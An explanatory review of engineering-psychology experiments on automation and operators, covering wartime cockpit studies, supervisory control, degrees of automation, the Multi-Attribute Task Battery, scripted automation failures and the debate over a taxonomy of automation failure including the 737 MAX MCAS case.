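# Engineering psychology experiments on how automation and autonomous agents change operator behaviour

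## How psychologists came to experiment on people who control machines

Roscoe (1997), in *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology*, calls engineering psychology "the science of human behavior in the operation of systems". These systems include aircraft, cars, power stations and air traffic control centres. Engineering psychologists help engineers design displays, controls and procedures that people can work with, and help employers select and train the people who use them. Much of their work now concerns automation, which is equipment or software that does part of a job a person would otherwise do. In an airliner or a nuclear plant, people and automatic controllers act on the same process, so changing the automation also changes the work left to the *operator*, the person responsible for that process.

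In this field's experiments, the psychologist gives operators a real or simulated process to run, changes some feature of the machine or the working conditions, keeps everything else as steady as possible, and records what the operators do. Other ways of studying operators are cheaper but provide weaker evidence about causes. Fitts (1951) and nine other American psychologists used several of these methods to plan a research programme in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*. They surveyed the opinions of sixty controllers and visited control centres, where they found wide dissatisfaction with a new type of board for tracking flights because an assistant could not see what the controller was doing. A survey can reveal such a complaint, but not how much a different board would change the controllers' work, because nobody has handled the same traffic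 with both boards.

Accident analysis has a different weakness, which is that investigators work backwards from a crash, usually without any record of the many flights on which a crew did the same thing and landed safely. Testing two finished systems under the same conditions shows a buyer which did better, but the systems differ in so many ways that the test rarely shows why. Fitts and his colleagues therefore distinguished evaluating a particular system from research into principles that designers could reuse. They wanted such research to begin before engineers had settled on a design. Experimenters therefore had to control the traffic load, the displays and each person's tasks, and be able to repeat them exactly, which in practice meant simulating most of them.

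According to the magazine The Psychologist, experiments published in 1949 found that people needed over seven seconds to read the aircraft altimeter of the 1940s, and misread it by 1,000 feet or more 11 per cent of the time. Fitts reported that changing only the face of the instrument cut the frequency of 1,000-foot errors by a factor of more than ten, a reduction that no crash investigation could have measured.

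### A Spitfire in the laboratory

In 1940 the Royal Air Force expected its fighter pilots to begin flying much longer sorties, escorting bombers to Germany instead of defending their own coast. Early fighters such as the Hurricane had a maximum loaded range of 525 miles, while the Mustang of 1942 could fly 2,080, according to Rolfe's *Two Cambridge Inventors*. Accidents and losses from fatigue already worried the Air Ministry, which took the problem to its Flying Personnel Research Committee. One of the committee's leading members was Frederic Bartlett, professor of experimental psychology at Cambridge.

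Bartlett thought the usual laboratory methods were unsuited to studying flying. Experimenters had people repeat a simple muscular or mental act until they tired, and so could record only how far the work deteriorated, when it slowed or sped up, and its final collapse. But a pilot has to coordinate many acts, and Bartlett wanted to see how a skill changes, and perhaps breaks down, when someone uses it for hours.

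Kenneth Craik, a younger colleague skilled at building instruments, made the apparatus. He first considered the Link Trainer, then the standard ground trainer, but its pneumatic mechanism gave him no way to record a pilot's performance in detail. He instead obtained the front end of a Spitfire, with its controls intact, and applied the principles of the mechanical calculating machines that Cambridge researchers were using to solve differential equations. *World War II and other historical influences* (Waterson, 2011) describes how the experimenters "sent out" pilots on a simulated flight, could drive every instrument mechanically, and recorded the pilots' movements for later analysis. Craik called the machine the Fatigue Apparatus, but it became known as the Cambridge Cockpit.

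A first report reached the committee in December 1940. Tired pilots made more control movements than fresh ones but misjudged their size and timing. They fixed on one instrument and let the others drift far outside the range they would normally tolerate. They overlooked signals at the edge of their attention, such as a falling fuel gauge. They did not notice their own standards slipping, and when they noticed they were flying less accurately, they tended to blame the apparatus. Further studies, which Rolfe lists, varied noise, sleep, alcohol, amphetamine and vitamins. In one series, crews flew a simulated five-hour bombing sortie from Norfolk to Germany in a ground trainer built to behave like a Wellington bomber.

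These results looked strong, but a field study then seemed to contradict them. The sociologist of science David Bloor reconstructs the episode from the archives in *The Cambridge Cockpit and the Paradoxes of Fatigue, 1940–1977* (2025). Data on landing accidents in Bomber Command appeared to show that fatigue made practically no difference to operations. Bloor calls this the landing-accident anomaly, and every attempt to resolve it failed, both during the war and after. The Cambridge group replied that real operations hid the effects of fatigue, and that the accident figures therefore did not refute the laboratory results.

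They may have been right. A pilot approaching a real runway at night has a much stronger reason to overcome his fatigue for the last ten minutes than a pilot in a laboratory does. Accident counts are also a coarse measure, since someone can fly badly for hours and still land without an accident. But the Air Ministry wanted to know about real sorties, and if pilots can suppress their fatigue whenever the landing is real, the Cockpit results mattered less to the Ministry than they first seemed to. The safest reading is that the experiments showed a change in skilled performance over long spells of work, but not that this change was causing crashes.

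The dispute was partly about what fatigue was. Bartlett held that it disturbed the timing of skilled actions but left their execution more or less intact. He took this idea from a Victorian theory that higher centres of the nervous system restrain lower ones. Researchers elsewhere started from different assumptions. German physiologists put airmen in centrifuges and altitude chambers, while American psychologists worked from performance figures for large groups. The British, German and American researchers reached different conclusions about what was supposedly one phenomenon.

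Anyone who experiments with a simulator faces the Cambridge problem of applying laboratory results to the job. Better equipment reduces this problem. The nuclear industry's *full-scope simulator* reproduces a whole control room and the process it controls. Researchers normally staff it with licensed operators, although the operators still know that they can't cause a real accident.

### The wheels and the flaps

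The second episode took place at Wright Field, an American military air base in Ohio. Pilots and copilots of the P-47 fighter and the B-17 and B-25 bombers often retracted the wheels just after landing when they meant to retract the flaps, the hinged surfaces on the wing that give extra lift at low speed. Accident reports during the war increasingly used the phrase "pilot error", which seemed an adequate description of these mistakes.

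In 1943 Lieutenant Alphonse Chapanis, the only psychologist at Wright Field by Roscoe's account, looked into why crews were retracting the wheels instead of the flaps after landing. He noticed that the wheel and flap controls sat side by side and were in most cases identical toggle switches or nearly identical levers. On the C-47 transport the two controls were apart and worked quite differently, and C-47 copilots did not make the mistake. As a quick remedy, mechanics fixed a small rubber-tyred wheel to the end of the wheel control and a wedge to the flap control. Crews of the modified aircraft stopped retracting their wheels on the runway, and after the war the shaped controls became a worldwide standard.

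Roscoe's story deserves some caution because he wrote largely from memory and correspondence, half a century later, and gives no counts of accidents before and after the change. The comparison with the C-47 is only suggestive, because a transport and a bomber differ in other ways besides the two levers. The modification is better evidence, since it changed the controls on the same type of aircraft. There is also independent evidence that pilots made this mistake. An Air Ministry history that Rolfe quotes lists raising the undercarriage instead of the flaps among the errors that newer aircraft had made possible. Donald Broadbent, who later directed the Cambridge group, remembered training in an aircraft with two identical levers under the seat. In a passage that Waterson quotes, he said the technology was fine but "badly matched to human beings".

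*Perspectives on Human Error* describes how, in 1947, investigators of military crashes again blamed the pilots, until Fitts and his colleague Jones studied pilots at work and found systematic causes in the cockpit. If the shape of a lever can cause errors, a psychologist can change the lever and see whether the errors change. Experiments on automation apply the same reasoning to equipment that acts on its own.

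### From controlling to supervising

The MRC Applied Psychology Unit's *Progress Report* (1946), from the Cambridge group that Craik had directed, defines two terms that are still useful for describing control without automation. A *display* presents the signals that the operator must interpret, and a *control* is any lever, switch or wheel that the operator uses to respond.

A driver (the operator) wants to hold a speed of 100 kilometres an hour (the goal). The speedometer (the display) reads 94, so the driver presses the accelerator (the control) and the car (the process) speeds up. The speedometer now reads 98, and this new reading is the feedback that guides the driver's next movement. The driver keeps repeating this loop, each time acting on the difference between the goal and the reading.

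Fitts and his colleagues described a pilot in steady flight as an "error-reducing servo". A servo is a device that measures the gap between the actual and the desired state and acts to close it. Pilots respond more slowly than most servos. In flight tests they cite, pilots who suddenly had to recover by instruments took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin moving the controls. Delay matters in any control loop because the process keeps changing in the meantime, and the correction may no longer fit.

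Problems can start in any part of the loop. The old altimeter was a bad display, the wheel and flap levers were bad controls, and Bartlett and Craik were studying how long hours affected the operator.

When the driver switches on cruise control, an automatic controller measures the speed, compares it with 100 and adjusts the throttle, so the original loop runs without the driver's foot. The driver now works in a second loop outside the first, setting the speed, watching how the car and the traffic behave, and braking when a lorry pulls out. Engineers call this *supervisory control*, which means controlling a process by setting goals for automation, watching it and intervening when needed. Most airline pilots and plant operators now spend much of their time doing this.

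A supervisor does less by hand and also loses some information. A driver on cruise control, for example, may not notice the start of a hill that they would have felt through the pedal. An operator who has stopped both acting on the process and following it, and so is slow to intervene, is *out of the loop*. Supervisors are not always out of the loop. A driver who keeps track of the speed and the gap ahead can step in at once, but the task doesn't require them to keep track.

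Fitts and his colleagues anticipated this difficulty. They described four possible futures for air traffic control. It might be fully automatic, with people building and maintaining the equipment; automatic, with people as monitors; or semi-automatic, with people performing certain critical functions; or people might keep the main tasks, helped by better displays, computers and communications. They distrusted the monitoring arrangement, arguing that a controller who has to take over in an emergency needs to know the traffic picture at that moment and for a short time before it, and that long periods of watching make people inattentive and bored. They suggested that engineers consider having machines monitor people instead and stop them from making dangerous mistakes. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind the report, warned in the foreword that readers might dispute this. Fitts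 and his colleagues agreed that their claim about monitoring was a hypothesis, and asked for tests of it in various kinds of work.

### Dividing the work

The same report contains the field's most famous list, which sets out what people could do better than the machines of the day and what the machines could do better than people.

| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
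| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

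Fitts and his colleagues drew up their list while trying to forecast what role people would have in a future traffic system, so that their sponsors would know what research to pay for. Later engineers often read the list more ambitiously, as a rule for giving each function to the person or the machine, whichever was better at it. Fitts and his colleagues admitted that some of their statements were little better than informed opinion and that they could not foresee what machines engineers would build. They noted that cost, training and the loss of manual skill in pilots who rely on the autopilot would also affect the choice. The first objective of their research programme was to measure the relative abilities that the list only sketched.

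The list's human column is now out of date, as they warned it might be, because AI systems can recognise patterns, recall relevant facts from enormous stores and reason inductively. Critics such as Sidney Dekker and David Woods raised a deeper objection, which would hold even if every entry were still correct. They argued that handing a function to a machine also creates new work, with new strengths and weaknesses, for the person who remains. Cruise control, for example, takes over the throttle but gives the driver the new job of monitoring it. On this view, a designer cannot divide the work using a list of separate abilities, and has to find out how people behave once the machine is in place. The list's defenders answer that somebody must still decide what to automate, and that appeals to good cooperation between people and machines do not help an engineer choose. Both points seem right,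 and both leave many questions for experimenters to study.

The list also assigns each function entirely to a person or a machine, although much real automation does only part of a function. In 2000 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens and the engineer Thomas Sheridan proposed a finer scheme that divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different level. For the later stages they drew on a ten-step scale of authority that dates from the 1970s. At the bottom the computer gives no help. At successively higher steps it offers a set of options, recommends one, carries out its recommendation if the operator approves, or acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a set time. At the top it acts without consulting or informing anyone.

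*Degree of automation* combines the two ideas into a measure of how much of a task the automation does, counting both the stages it covers and its authority at each. For example, an aid might help an air traffic controller keep aircraft apart. At a low degree of automation, the aid collects radar positions and flight plans, projects the flight paths forward and highlights two aircraft that will pass too close. The controller decides which of them should turn and gives the instruction by radio. At a high degree, the aid also selects the turn and transmits it to the aircraft unless the controller cancels it within a few seconds. One of the field's central questions is whether a high degree of automation helps with ordinary traffic but makes it harder to recover when the aid fails.

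These two designs are easy to rank because the second does everything the first does and more. Other pairs are harder to rank. One aid might analyse the traffic very well but leave every decision to the controller, while another analyses it crudely but acts on its own. Neither clearly has the higher degree of automation, and an experimenter who compares them changes both the quality of the analysis and who makes the decisions.

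### A shift with the conflict aid

*Routine performance* is the quality of the controller's work while the aid works as intended. The aid's *reliability* is the share of occasions on which it does its task correctly, so an aid that correctly classifies 95 of every 100 pairs of aircraft is 95 per cent reliable. *Reliance* is leaving a pair alone because the aid is silent. *Compliance* is moving an aircraft because the aid gave an alarm or recommended a turn. A controller can rely heavily on the aid but rarely comply with it, or the reverse.

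*Complacency* means checking the automation less than its reliability warrants. It is easy to accuse an operator of complacency after an accident, but proving it is hard because that requires a standard for how much checking would have been enough.

Suppose the aid then misses a pair of converging aircraft. Researchers disagree about how broadly to define *automation failure*. The software may have done what its designers specified, and missed the conflict because one aircraft climbed faster than they had allowed for. In that case, the miss is a failure if the term covers any occasion on which automation does not do what the operator needs, but not if it covers only malfunctions. The definition affects what an experimenter simulates, and so what the operators in the study have to cope with.

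*Return-to-manual performance* is how accurately and quickly the controller then does the job that the aid failed to do. Psychologists often measure *situation awareness* and *workload* as well. Situation awareness is knowing the current state of the process, what it means and what will happen next. Here it would include knowing where the two aircraft are, that they are converging, and how soon they will meet. Workload is the demand of the task relative to the operator's capacity to meet it, so the same traffic can be a light workload for one controller and a heavy one for another.

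Designers can also vary *transparency*, which is how much the automation shows the operator about what it is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. An aid that recommends a left turn might display only the instruction, or it might also show the projected paths and the conflict that the turn would avoid.

This matters even more with an *autonomous agent*, automation that pursues a goal over several steps and chooses its own actions within limits set by people. The conflict aid deals with one pair of aircraft at a time. An agent told to keep arrivals two minutes apart might slow, reroute and reorder aircraft for an hour, revising its plan as the weather changed. A controller who doubted its sixth instruction would first have to work out the purpose of the previous five.

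## Building the simulated task and the automation inside it

To study how air traffic controllers cope when a conflict-detection aid fails to flag a conflict between two aircraft, an experimenter has to simulate the traffic, the display and the aid, make the aid fail, and decide which parts of the real job to keep. Keeping more of the job usually leaves the experimenter with less control. In a simple task, the experimenter controls almost everything that happens, and most people can learn the task quickly, so large numbers can take part. A realistic task needs highly trained participants, who are scarce. They also solve problems in their own way, so two crews who start with the same fault may face very different situations ten minutes later.

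The simplest task in common use is the tracking task. A circle drifts at random across a screen, and the participant uses a joystick to bring it back to a square in the middle. The participant corrects errors continually, like a driver watching the speedometer, but without the road, traffic or destination. The experimenter sets the speed of the drift and records the distance between circle and square many times a second. Automating the task means letting the computer supply the joystick's input, and the automation fails when it lets the circle wander. Anyone can take part, and two sessions can present identical circle movements. But the participant has nothing to diagnose or plan and nobody to talk to. With nothing else to watch, the participant also has little reason to look away once the automation takes over, and looking away is one of the behaviours experimenters most want to study.

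### The Multi-Attribute Task Battery

The usual remedy is to give people several jobs at once. Comstock and Arnegard at NASA built the Multi-Attribute Task Battery for this purpose more than thirty years ago, and other laboratories have been rewriting it since. *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* (Vogl, McCurry and colleagues, 2024) describes that history and presents the US Army's version. Four tasks run at the same time on one screen.

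| Task | What the participant does | What the Army version's automation does when the experimenter makes it imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| System monitoring | Presses the matching joystick button when one of four lights comes on | Presses the right button every time, but late |
| Communications | Listens for one call sign among others, then sets the radio, channel and frequency that the voice gives | Enters the right settings every time, but late |
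| Tracking | Holds a drifting circle inside a central square | Keeps the circle at a steady distance from the square |
| Resource management | Keeps two draining fuel tanks at 2,000 units by switching eight pumps | Lets the tanks drift past a threshold before correcting them |

The fuel task requires some strategy. Two of the supply tanks never run dry, but their pumps are typically slow. Two others have faster pumps but start with only 1,000 units each. Pumps also sometimes shut off or fail, so a plan that worked for five minutes may stop working.

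The Battery makes participants divide their attention as they would in a cockpit, but without flying. People who have never flown can therefore take part, which is useful because, as Vogl and colleagues point out, few research institutions have plentiful access to trained pilots. However, the four tasks are unrelated. In an aircraft, the fuel reading, the route and the radio call all concern the same flight, so a pilot may catch a fault in one by noticing that it doesn't fit the others. A participant using the Battery can't do that, because neglecting a light, for example, has no effect on the fuel.

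Early versions gave experimenters little control over the automation. NASA's original MATB could automate the tracking and fuel tasks, and its later update, MATB-II, could automate only tracking. OpenMATB, a free version written in Python, can automate all four tasks, but its base version has no setting for making the automation imperfect, so experimenters must program any errors themselves. Versions from the US Air Force and Tennessee State University let experimenters set the automation's reliability directly.

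The Army version does too. For each task the experimenter chooses a number from 0 to 100, and can choose a new one each time the automation comes on, so that it appears to deteriorate or improve during a session. For the lights and the radio, the program turns this number into a delay:

T = L − (R × L) / 100

Here L is the time allowed for a response, R is the reliability setting, and T is how long the automation waits before responding. If a light stays on for ten seconds, the automation presses the button after 2.5 seconds at a setting of 75 and after five seconds at a setting of 50.

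This is an unusual meaning of reliability. A conflict aid that is 75 per cent reliable in the ordinary sense gets one pair of aircraft in four wrong, whereas the Battery's automation at 75 responds correctly to every light but slowly, so the participant never has an error to catch. By the formula, a setting of 0 delays the response until the light is about to go out anyway, so an experimenter could probably imitate a run of misses by dropping the setting to 0 for a while. But two experiments that both report "75 per cent reliable" automation may have used automation that behaved very differently, and a reader has to check how each one produced the figure.

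### Airspace, roads and control rooms

In simplified air traffic control tasks, participants judge from the positions, heights and speeds of aircraft whether any two will come too close, as real controllers do. The tasks leave out most of the radio work, the coordination with neighbouring sectors and the years of familiarity with local traffic. Students can learn them, and the experimenter can give every student the same traffic, with the same conflict at the same minute. Working controllers can take part in fuller versions, but they are hard to recruit, and their professional habits may not fit a sector with simplified rules.

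Driving-simulator studies have an advantage in recruitment, because the people who will use automated cars are ordinary drivers. This also limits how far their results apply to industry. Skraaning and Jamieson, who run experiments with nuclear control-room crews, accept several road-safety researchers' point that members of the public and trained industrial operators differ in knowledge, expertise, motivation and working conditions. A simulator reproduces the view, controls and traffic of real driving, but not the risk of injury.

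Simulator studies had found that people respond late and swerve harder after a spell of automated driving, especially a long one, but nobody knew how far this held in a real car. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues tested this on a track in *Automation Aftereffects*. Seventeen people followed a lead vehicle and met a road-work zone four times: twice while driving manually, once after a short spell of automation and once after a long one. Testing in a real car had drawbacks. The group was small, the drivers met the same obstacle repeatedly, and experimenters cannot stage a likely collision with a person in the car.

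Since the Cambridge Cockpit, flight simulators have been able to reproduce instruments, controls and the aircraft's response very well, but they usually need pilots. Vogl and colleagues add that few of the freely available simulators produce data good enough for research.

The full-scope nuclear simulator keeps the most of the real task, including the procedures, the alarms and the crew, which also makes it hard to control. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had this problem when it set up its own experiments. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues explain in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* that real operators can reach a successful outcome by many different paths, which makes their behaviour difficult to compare. The Commission therefore put a formerly licensed operator from the research team into the crew as the senior reactor operator, who directs the others. This *confederate*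 runs every session in the same way, so participants have much the same experience. However, a real crew copes with trouble partly through the senior operator's decisions, which no longer vary in this arrangement.

The Commission's first three experiments used novices. A fourth used formerly licensed operators to see whether the findings from novices held. They worked on both a full-scope simulator with traditional analogue panels and a digital part-task simulator, which reproduces only some of the job.

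That check is worth doing because results from simple tasks may not hold in real workplaces. Xing and Hughes Green, writing about nuclear regulation, share the concern that laboratory experiments with a few simple tasks generally fail to predict how people perform with automation in complex process control. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, question whether the existing data on human performance are suitable for design decisions in such workplaces. Simple settings are still useful. The Battery can show that changing one feature of the automation changes behaviour, an effect that may be impossible to detect among the many competing influences in a control room, but it can't show that the effect is large enough to matter there.

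### Changing one feature at a time

Inside whichever setting they choose, experimenters mostly vary five features of the automation:

- its degree of automation
- its reliability
- the type of error it makes, which for an alarm is either a miss or a false alarm
- the information it shows about its state, its reasons or its own reliability
- who may start or stop it.

The last of these, who decides when a task is automated, is fairly easy to isolate in the Army's version of the Battery. In one arrangement, the participant switches the automation for each task on and off with a mouse. In another, the participant still decides, but the background of the switch blinks red when performance falls below a threshold. In a third, the program takes over the task, either at a fixed time or when performance drops, and locks the switch until a set time has passed or performance has stabilised. The lights,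 radio calls, drift, fuel and quality of the automation can be the same in all three.

The degree of automation is much harder to isolate. Of the two conflict aids, one only highlights converging aircraft, and the other also turns them unless the controller cancels. The designer of the second aid might also draw the projected flight paths on the display, so that the controller can judge the turn before it goes out. If people with the more automated aid then recovered better when it failed, the reason could be that the automation had freed them to think ahead or that the drawn paths had shown them the traffic. Because the two features changed together, their effects are *confounded*, and no amount of data from these two groups can separate them.

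The simplest fix is to draw the paths in both conditions. An experimenter who also wants to study the paths can test each aid with and without them. This doubles the number of conditions to four, but it also shows whether the paths help more with one aid than with the other.

Some confounds can't be removed this way because the features inherently overlap. A controller who sees a recommended turn, for example, also learns that the aid has found a conflict and which aircraft to move. In such cases the experimenter can ask a narrower question. Watkins and colleagues compared two intermediate levels of automation, *management by consent*, in which automation acts only after the operator approves, and *management by exception*, in which it acts unless the operator intervenes. Both can display the same proposal, so the main difference is what happens when the operator does nothing. But management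 by exception also imposes a deadline, because the operator has to veto an action before it happens. In some of the Commission's scenarios, operators under management by exception reported more time pressure.

Experimenters comparing degrees of automation also need to keep reliability equal. An aid that detects conflicts and then selects turns can err at either step. If each step is right 95 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the aid gets both right about 90 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.95). If it is compared with a 95 per cent reliable aid that only detects conflicts, a difference in operator behaviour could come from the degree of automation or from the reliability. The experimenter can avoid this by scripting the errors so that both aids fail on the same pairs of aircraft and no others.

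Two aids can have the same percentage reliability but make different types of error. Suppose a session contains 200 pairs of aircraft, 20 of which are in conflict, and the aid makes ten errors, so it is 95 per cent reliable. If all ten are misses, it fails to detect half of the conflicts. If all ten are false alarms, it detects every conflict, but a third of its 30 alarms are false. A controller would be wise to treat these two aids very differently, so an experimenter who wants to study reliability has to keep the mixture of errors fixed, and should report it.

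### Scripting the failures

Experimenters usually script the automation's failures. They decide how many there will be, when they will happen, how visible they will be and what to tell participants beforehand.

It is hard to choose how many failures to include because only the first can be a complete surprise. Somebody who has just seen the aid miss a conflict will probably watch it more closely. But if each person meets only one failure, each supplies only one observation. If half of forty participants notice the failure, the estimated detection rate of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. Experimenters can recruit that many students but not that many licensed nuclear crews, so when they work with crews they repeat the failure and try to disguise it.

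Skraaning and Jamieson describe a script of this kind in three phases. In the first phase, the crew spent about half an hour on a routine test of the pressure relief system, opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One of them failed and left a relief valve stuck open, which gave the crew a chance to notice the fault and close a block valve coupled to it, as they were supposed to. In the second, a separate disturbance, such as a leak or the loss of a cooling pump, activated the relief system, and the stuck valve could now cause rapid cooling and a loss of coolant. In the third, the reactor shut down automatically, which activated the relief system again. The scenario had four variants, each with a different faulty valve and a different disturbance, and the experimenters randomly assigned them to four degrees of automation.

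According to Skraaning and Jamieson, crews that had closed one block valve did not go on to close the next without much thought. Some crews discovered the solution, some tried less productive approaches and some never solved the problem. Those who found the solution applied it at different points. Repetition therefore didn't make the task trivial, though it may have made the later faults less surprising than the first.

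Experimenters have more freedom in timing the failure, which they can place early or late, in a quiet spell or when the participant is busiest. Pipkorn and colleagues varied the time spent in automation before the road works. In team experiments, a fixed timetable also helps the experimenter compare teams. Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* describes a simulated space mission with a mission control, a space station, a lunar colony with an untrustworthy robot, and a rover on Mars. Every player had a script of actions and messages, and problems, such as an asteroid striking the Moon, occurred at set times.

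How visible a failure is depends largely on whether the automation signals it. Many driving experiments use a take-over request, an alert that tells the driver to resume control. In a silent failure, the car gives no alert and continues towards a hazard it hasn't detected. Experiments with a take-over request mainly measure how quickly drivers can resume control, whereas the results of silent failures also depend on whether the driver was watching. An average across both kinds of failure would therefore be of little use to a designer.

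Participants may also get clues about failures from outside the automation. Hopkins (2019), in *Human Automation Coordination*, used a driving simulator to compare unpredictable failures with predictable ones, which came with external cues that the automation might be about to fail. Hopkins also varied whether drivers saw a display of the automation's reliability. Warnings before the session work in a similar way. Participants told that an aid "may sometimes make mistakes" will probably check it more than those told only how to switch it on. If the experimenter says nothing about mistakes, the experiment may show how people behave when they assume a machine works. Whether that matches the job depends on what real operators know about their equipment.

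Shayne Loft, an Australian psychologist, criticises these experiments, including his own, because participants cannot learn when the automation is likely to fail, as operators often can at work. Experimenters typically give each participant a fixed quota of failures at random moments. In most studies, Loft writes in a passage that Skraaning and Jamieson quote, "the only learnable context for system reliability is the frequency of automation failure". A participant can work out that the aid misses one conflict in ten but cannot predict which one. In the aviation and defence settings Loft has observed, reliability depends on the circumstances, and people come to understand their automation well enough to predict when they will have to intervene. Skraaning and Jamieson recognise the same thing in nuclear plants, and Jamieson admits to the same limitation in his own experiments.

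Random timing is meant to stop participants from guessing when a failure is due and watching only then. But a skilled operator has good reasons to watch selectively. If a conflict aid tends to miss climbing aircraft, a controller who knows this will check the climbing ones and leave the rest alone. In an experiment with random misses, the same strategy gains nothing, and the controller's light checking of level traffic looks like complacency. Tying failures to a cause that participants can discover would fix this, but the experiment would take longer because participants need time to learn the pattern, and some would learn it better than others.

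### What counts as an automation failure

In the nuclear script, a stuck valve prevented the automated procedure from continuing because the conditions for its next step were not met. Critics of the experiment objected that the valve had failed, not the automation. This objection assumes the narrow definition of automation failure, which covers only malfunctions of the automation itself.

The Boeing 737 MAX had a system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed close to a stall, the condition in which the wing loses lift. According to *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024), the original version acted when a sensor indicated that the wing met the air at too steep an angle, the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted. It then trimmed the nose down for 8.5 seconds, and repeated this for as long as the conditions held.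 In the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes, the sensor reading was false. A person watching that signal would have seen a stall warning throughout a normal, accelerating climb and concluded that the sensor was broken. The software had no way to detect this, so it pushed the nose down as its designers had specified.

MCAS did not fail by the narrow definition. Van Paassen and colleagues find that definition unhelpful because operators regard any loss of the automation's support, or any erroneous behaviour, as a failure. At the other extreme, Sebok and Wickens had proposed in 2017 to count any unexpected behaviour by automation as a failure. Skraaning and Jamieson wanted a definition between the two, broad enough to cover what happens in real plants and aircraft but specific enough for researchers to agree on what an experiment was testing. In 2024 they proposed a taxonomy of failure mechanisms,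 meaning characteristic ways in which components, software, automatic systems and people work badly, individually or together.

| Category | What goes wrong | An aviation case |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary automation failure | The automation loses a function, for example through a loss of power or a failed instrument | Midwest Express 490: ice on the instruments removed reliable airspeed readings |
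| Systemic automation failure | Sensors, logic and automatic functions combine badly, or the automation meets conditions outside its design | Air Transat 236: an active automatic system camouflaged the failure of a component |
| Human-automation interaction breakdown | The design hides modes from people, misleads them or divides authority badly | Asiana 214: the automation had unexpected or hidden modes |
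| Human and organisational slips and misconceptions | People misuse or misunderstand the automation, often because of poor training, excessive workload or bad policy | Eastern 401: somebody deactivated the automation inadvertently |

The first three categories, but not the fourth, come under the heading "automation-induced human performance challenges". The fourth category's exclusion became one of the most contested features of the scheme. Fifteen commentaries appeared in response.

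Mica Endsley, who researches situation awareness, objected that the taxonomy doesn't separate causes from effects, that its fourth category blames operators for problems that designers and organisations create, and that no evidence shows people respond differently to the different categories. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that a taxonomy is a classification and was never meant to be a causal model. They also pointed out that their original wording attributes most of the slips to factors such as inadequate training, poor usability and fatigue, which seems a fair reply. They agreed that evidence of different responses was lacking, and said that experiments on systemic failures in nuclear simulators were under way.

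Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, questioned where the system ends. If automation fails because nobody tested it in the conditions it met, the failure might be the organisation's. Chiou also warned that labels such as "automation failure" or "human performance challenges" can lead investigators to blame the technology or the operator, even if the labels' creators did not intend this, and suggested letting labels overlap instead of using separate columns. Skraaning and Jamieson reworded parts of the taxonomy to guard against misplaced blame. Their own examples support overlapping labels, since they place the crashes of Asiana 214 and Turkish Airlines 1951 under both systemic failures and interaction breakdowns.

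Loft also found overlaps, and asked how a systemic failure caused by hidden faults in the logic differs from an interaction breakdown caused by hidden modes. The reply was that designers typically include hidden modes on purpose, even if unwisely, but don't intend logical faults. That difference matters to an engineer, but an operator can't see a designer's intentions. If two failures look the same on the display, an experimenter has no reason to expect operators to respond differently. A scheme for predicting what operators will do would have to start from what they can observe. The taxonomy is more useful as a checklist for people writing scripts, which is what Skraaning and Jamieson say they designed it for.

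Others wanted a different scheme or none. Van Paassen and colleagues proposed four classes based on mechanism: basic failures, design-induced failures, failures of coordination and systemic failures. Their example of a design-induced failure is a device that opened the cockpit door when a 737 MAX lost cabin pressure, as intended, but slammed it into a lavatory door, blocking the lavatory door. Cooke and several others wanted to treat human slips as part of the same system as the machine. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that the concept of automation failure would then eventually cover every bad outcome, and that experimenters could no longer build it into a scenario. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, argued that the profession's main job is to specify how displays show what the automation is doing, whether it has failed or is performing as designed.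 Skraaning and Jamieson thought this too modest, since designers would want to know which failures recur before designing displays for them.

Boeing's designers and test pilots expected 737 MAX crews to treat an MCAS failure as runaway trim, for which pilots had a checklist. But the faulty instruments that triggered MCAS also caused many alarms and false readings, so the pilots were already busy diagnosing several problems when the nose went down. An experimenter who simulates the unwanted trim without the alarms gives pilots a much easier task than those crews had, and will probably overestimate how well people recover.

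In practice, the scripts used in studies of vehicle automation rarely include systemic failures. Skraaning and Jamieson quote a review by Kanaan and Donmez, two driving researchers, who examined 164 studies and fitted 93 failure events to the taxonomy. Unexpected or hidden modes of operation accounted for 82 studies, or 88 per cent. Another 22, which the quoted passage gives as 20 per cent, used take-overs that could come from elementary faults in logic, programming or hardware. Only two used systemic failures. The figures are not fully consistent, since 22 out of 93 is nearly 24 per cent, and the three counts add up to 106, which suggests that some studies fall under two headings. Systemic failures are still too rare for these discrepancies to affect the conclusion.

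The count supports the complaint about lack of variety. However, Skraaning and Jamieson had suspected that experimenters almost always simulate a sudden, unexplained loss of function, and in driving research that was the less common choice. Among the reasons Kanaan and Donmez suggested for the narrow range were convenience, limited resources and uncertainty about how new technology will fail. They also suggested that many research questions don't require a variety of failures, which is a reasonable defence of an individual study. Someone comparing two alert sounds, for example, can use one standard take-over throughout. But if a field consists only of such studies, researchers will still know little about systemic failures.

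Experimenters can test whether the kind of failure changes what people do. Cooke reports one such experiment by Demir and colleagues, in which teams of three took reconnaissance photographs from a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. In some cases, part of the display that gave location information failed. In others, the third team member, a confederate playing an autonomous agent, failed in specific ways, such as misunderstanding a message. The two participants worked around display failures by passing each other the missing information. When the agent failed, they could succeed only by repeating their request until it complied, and many teams moved on without the photograph. Some participants thought the mistake must be their own, because they expected an artificial intelligence to know the task better than a beginner.

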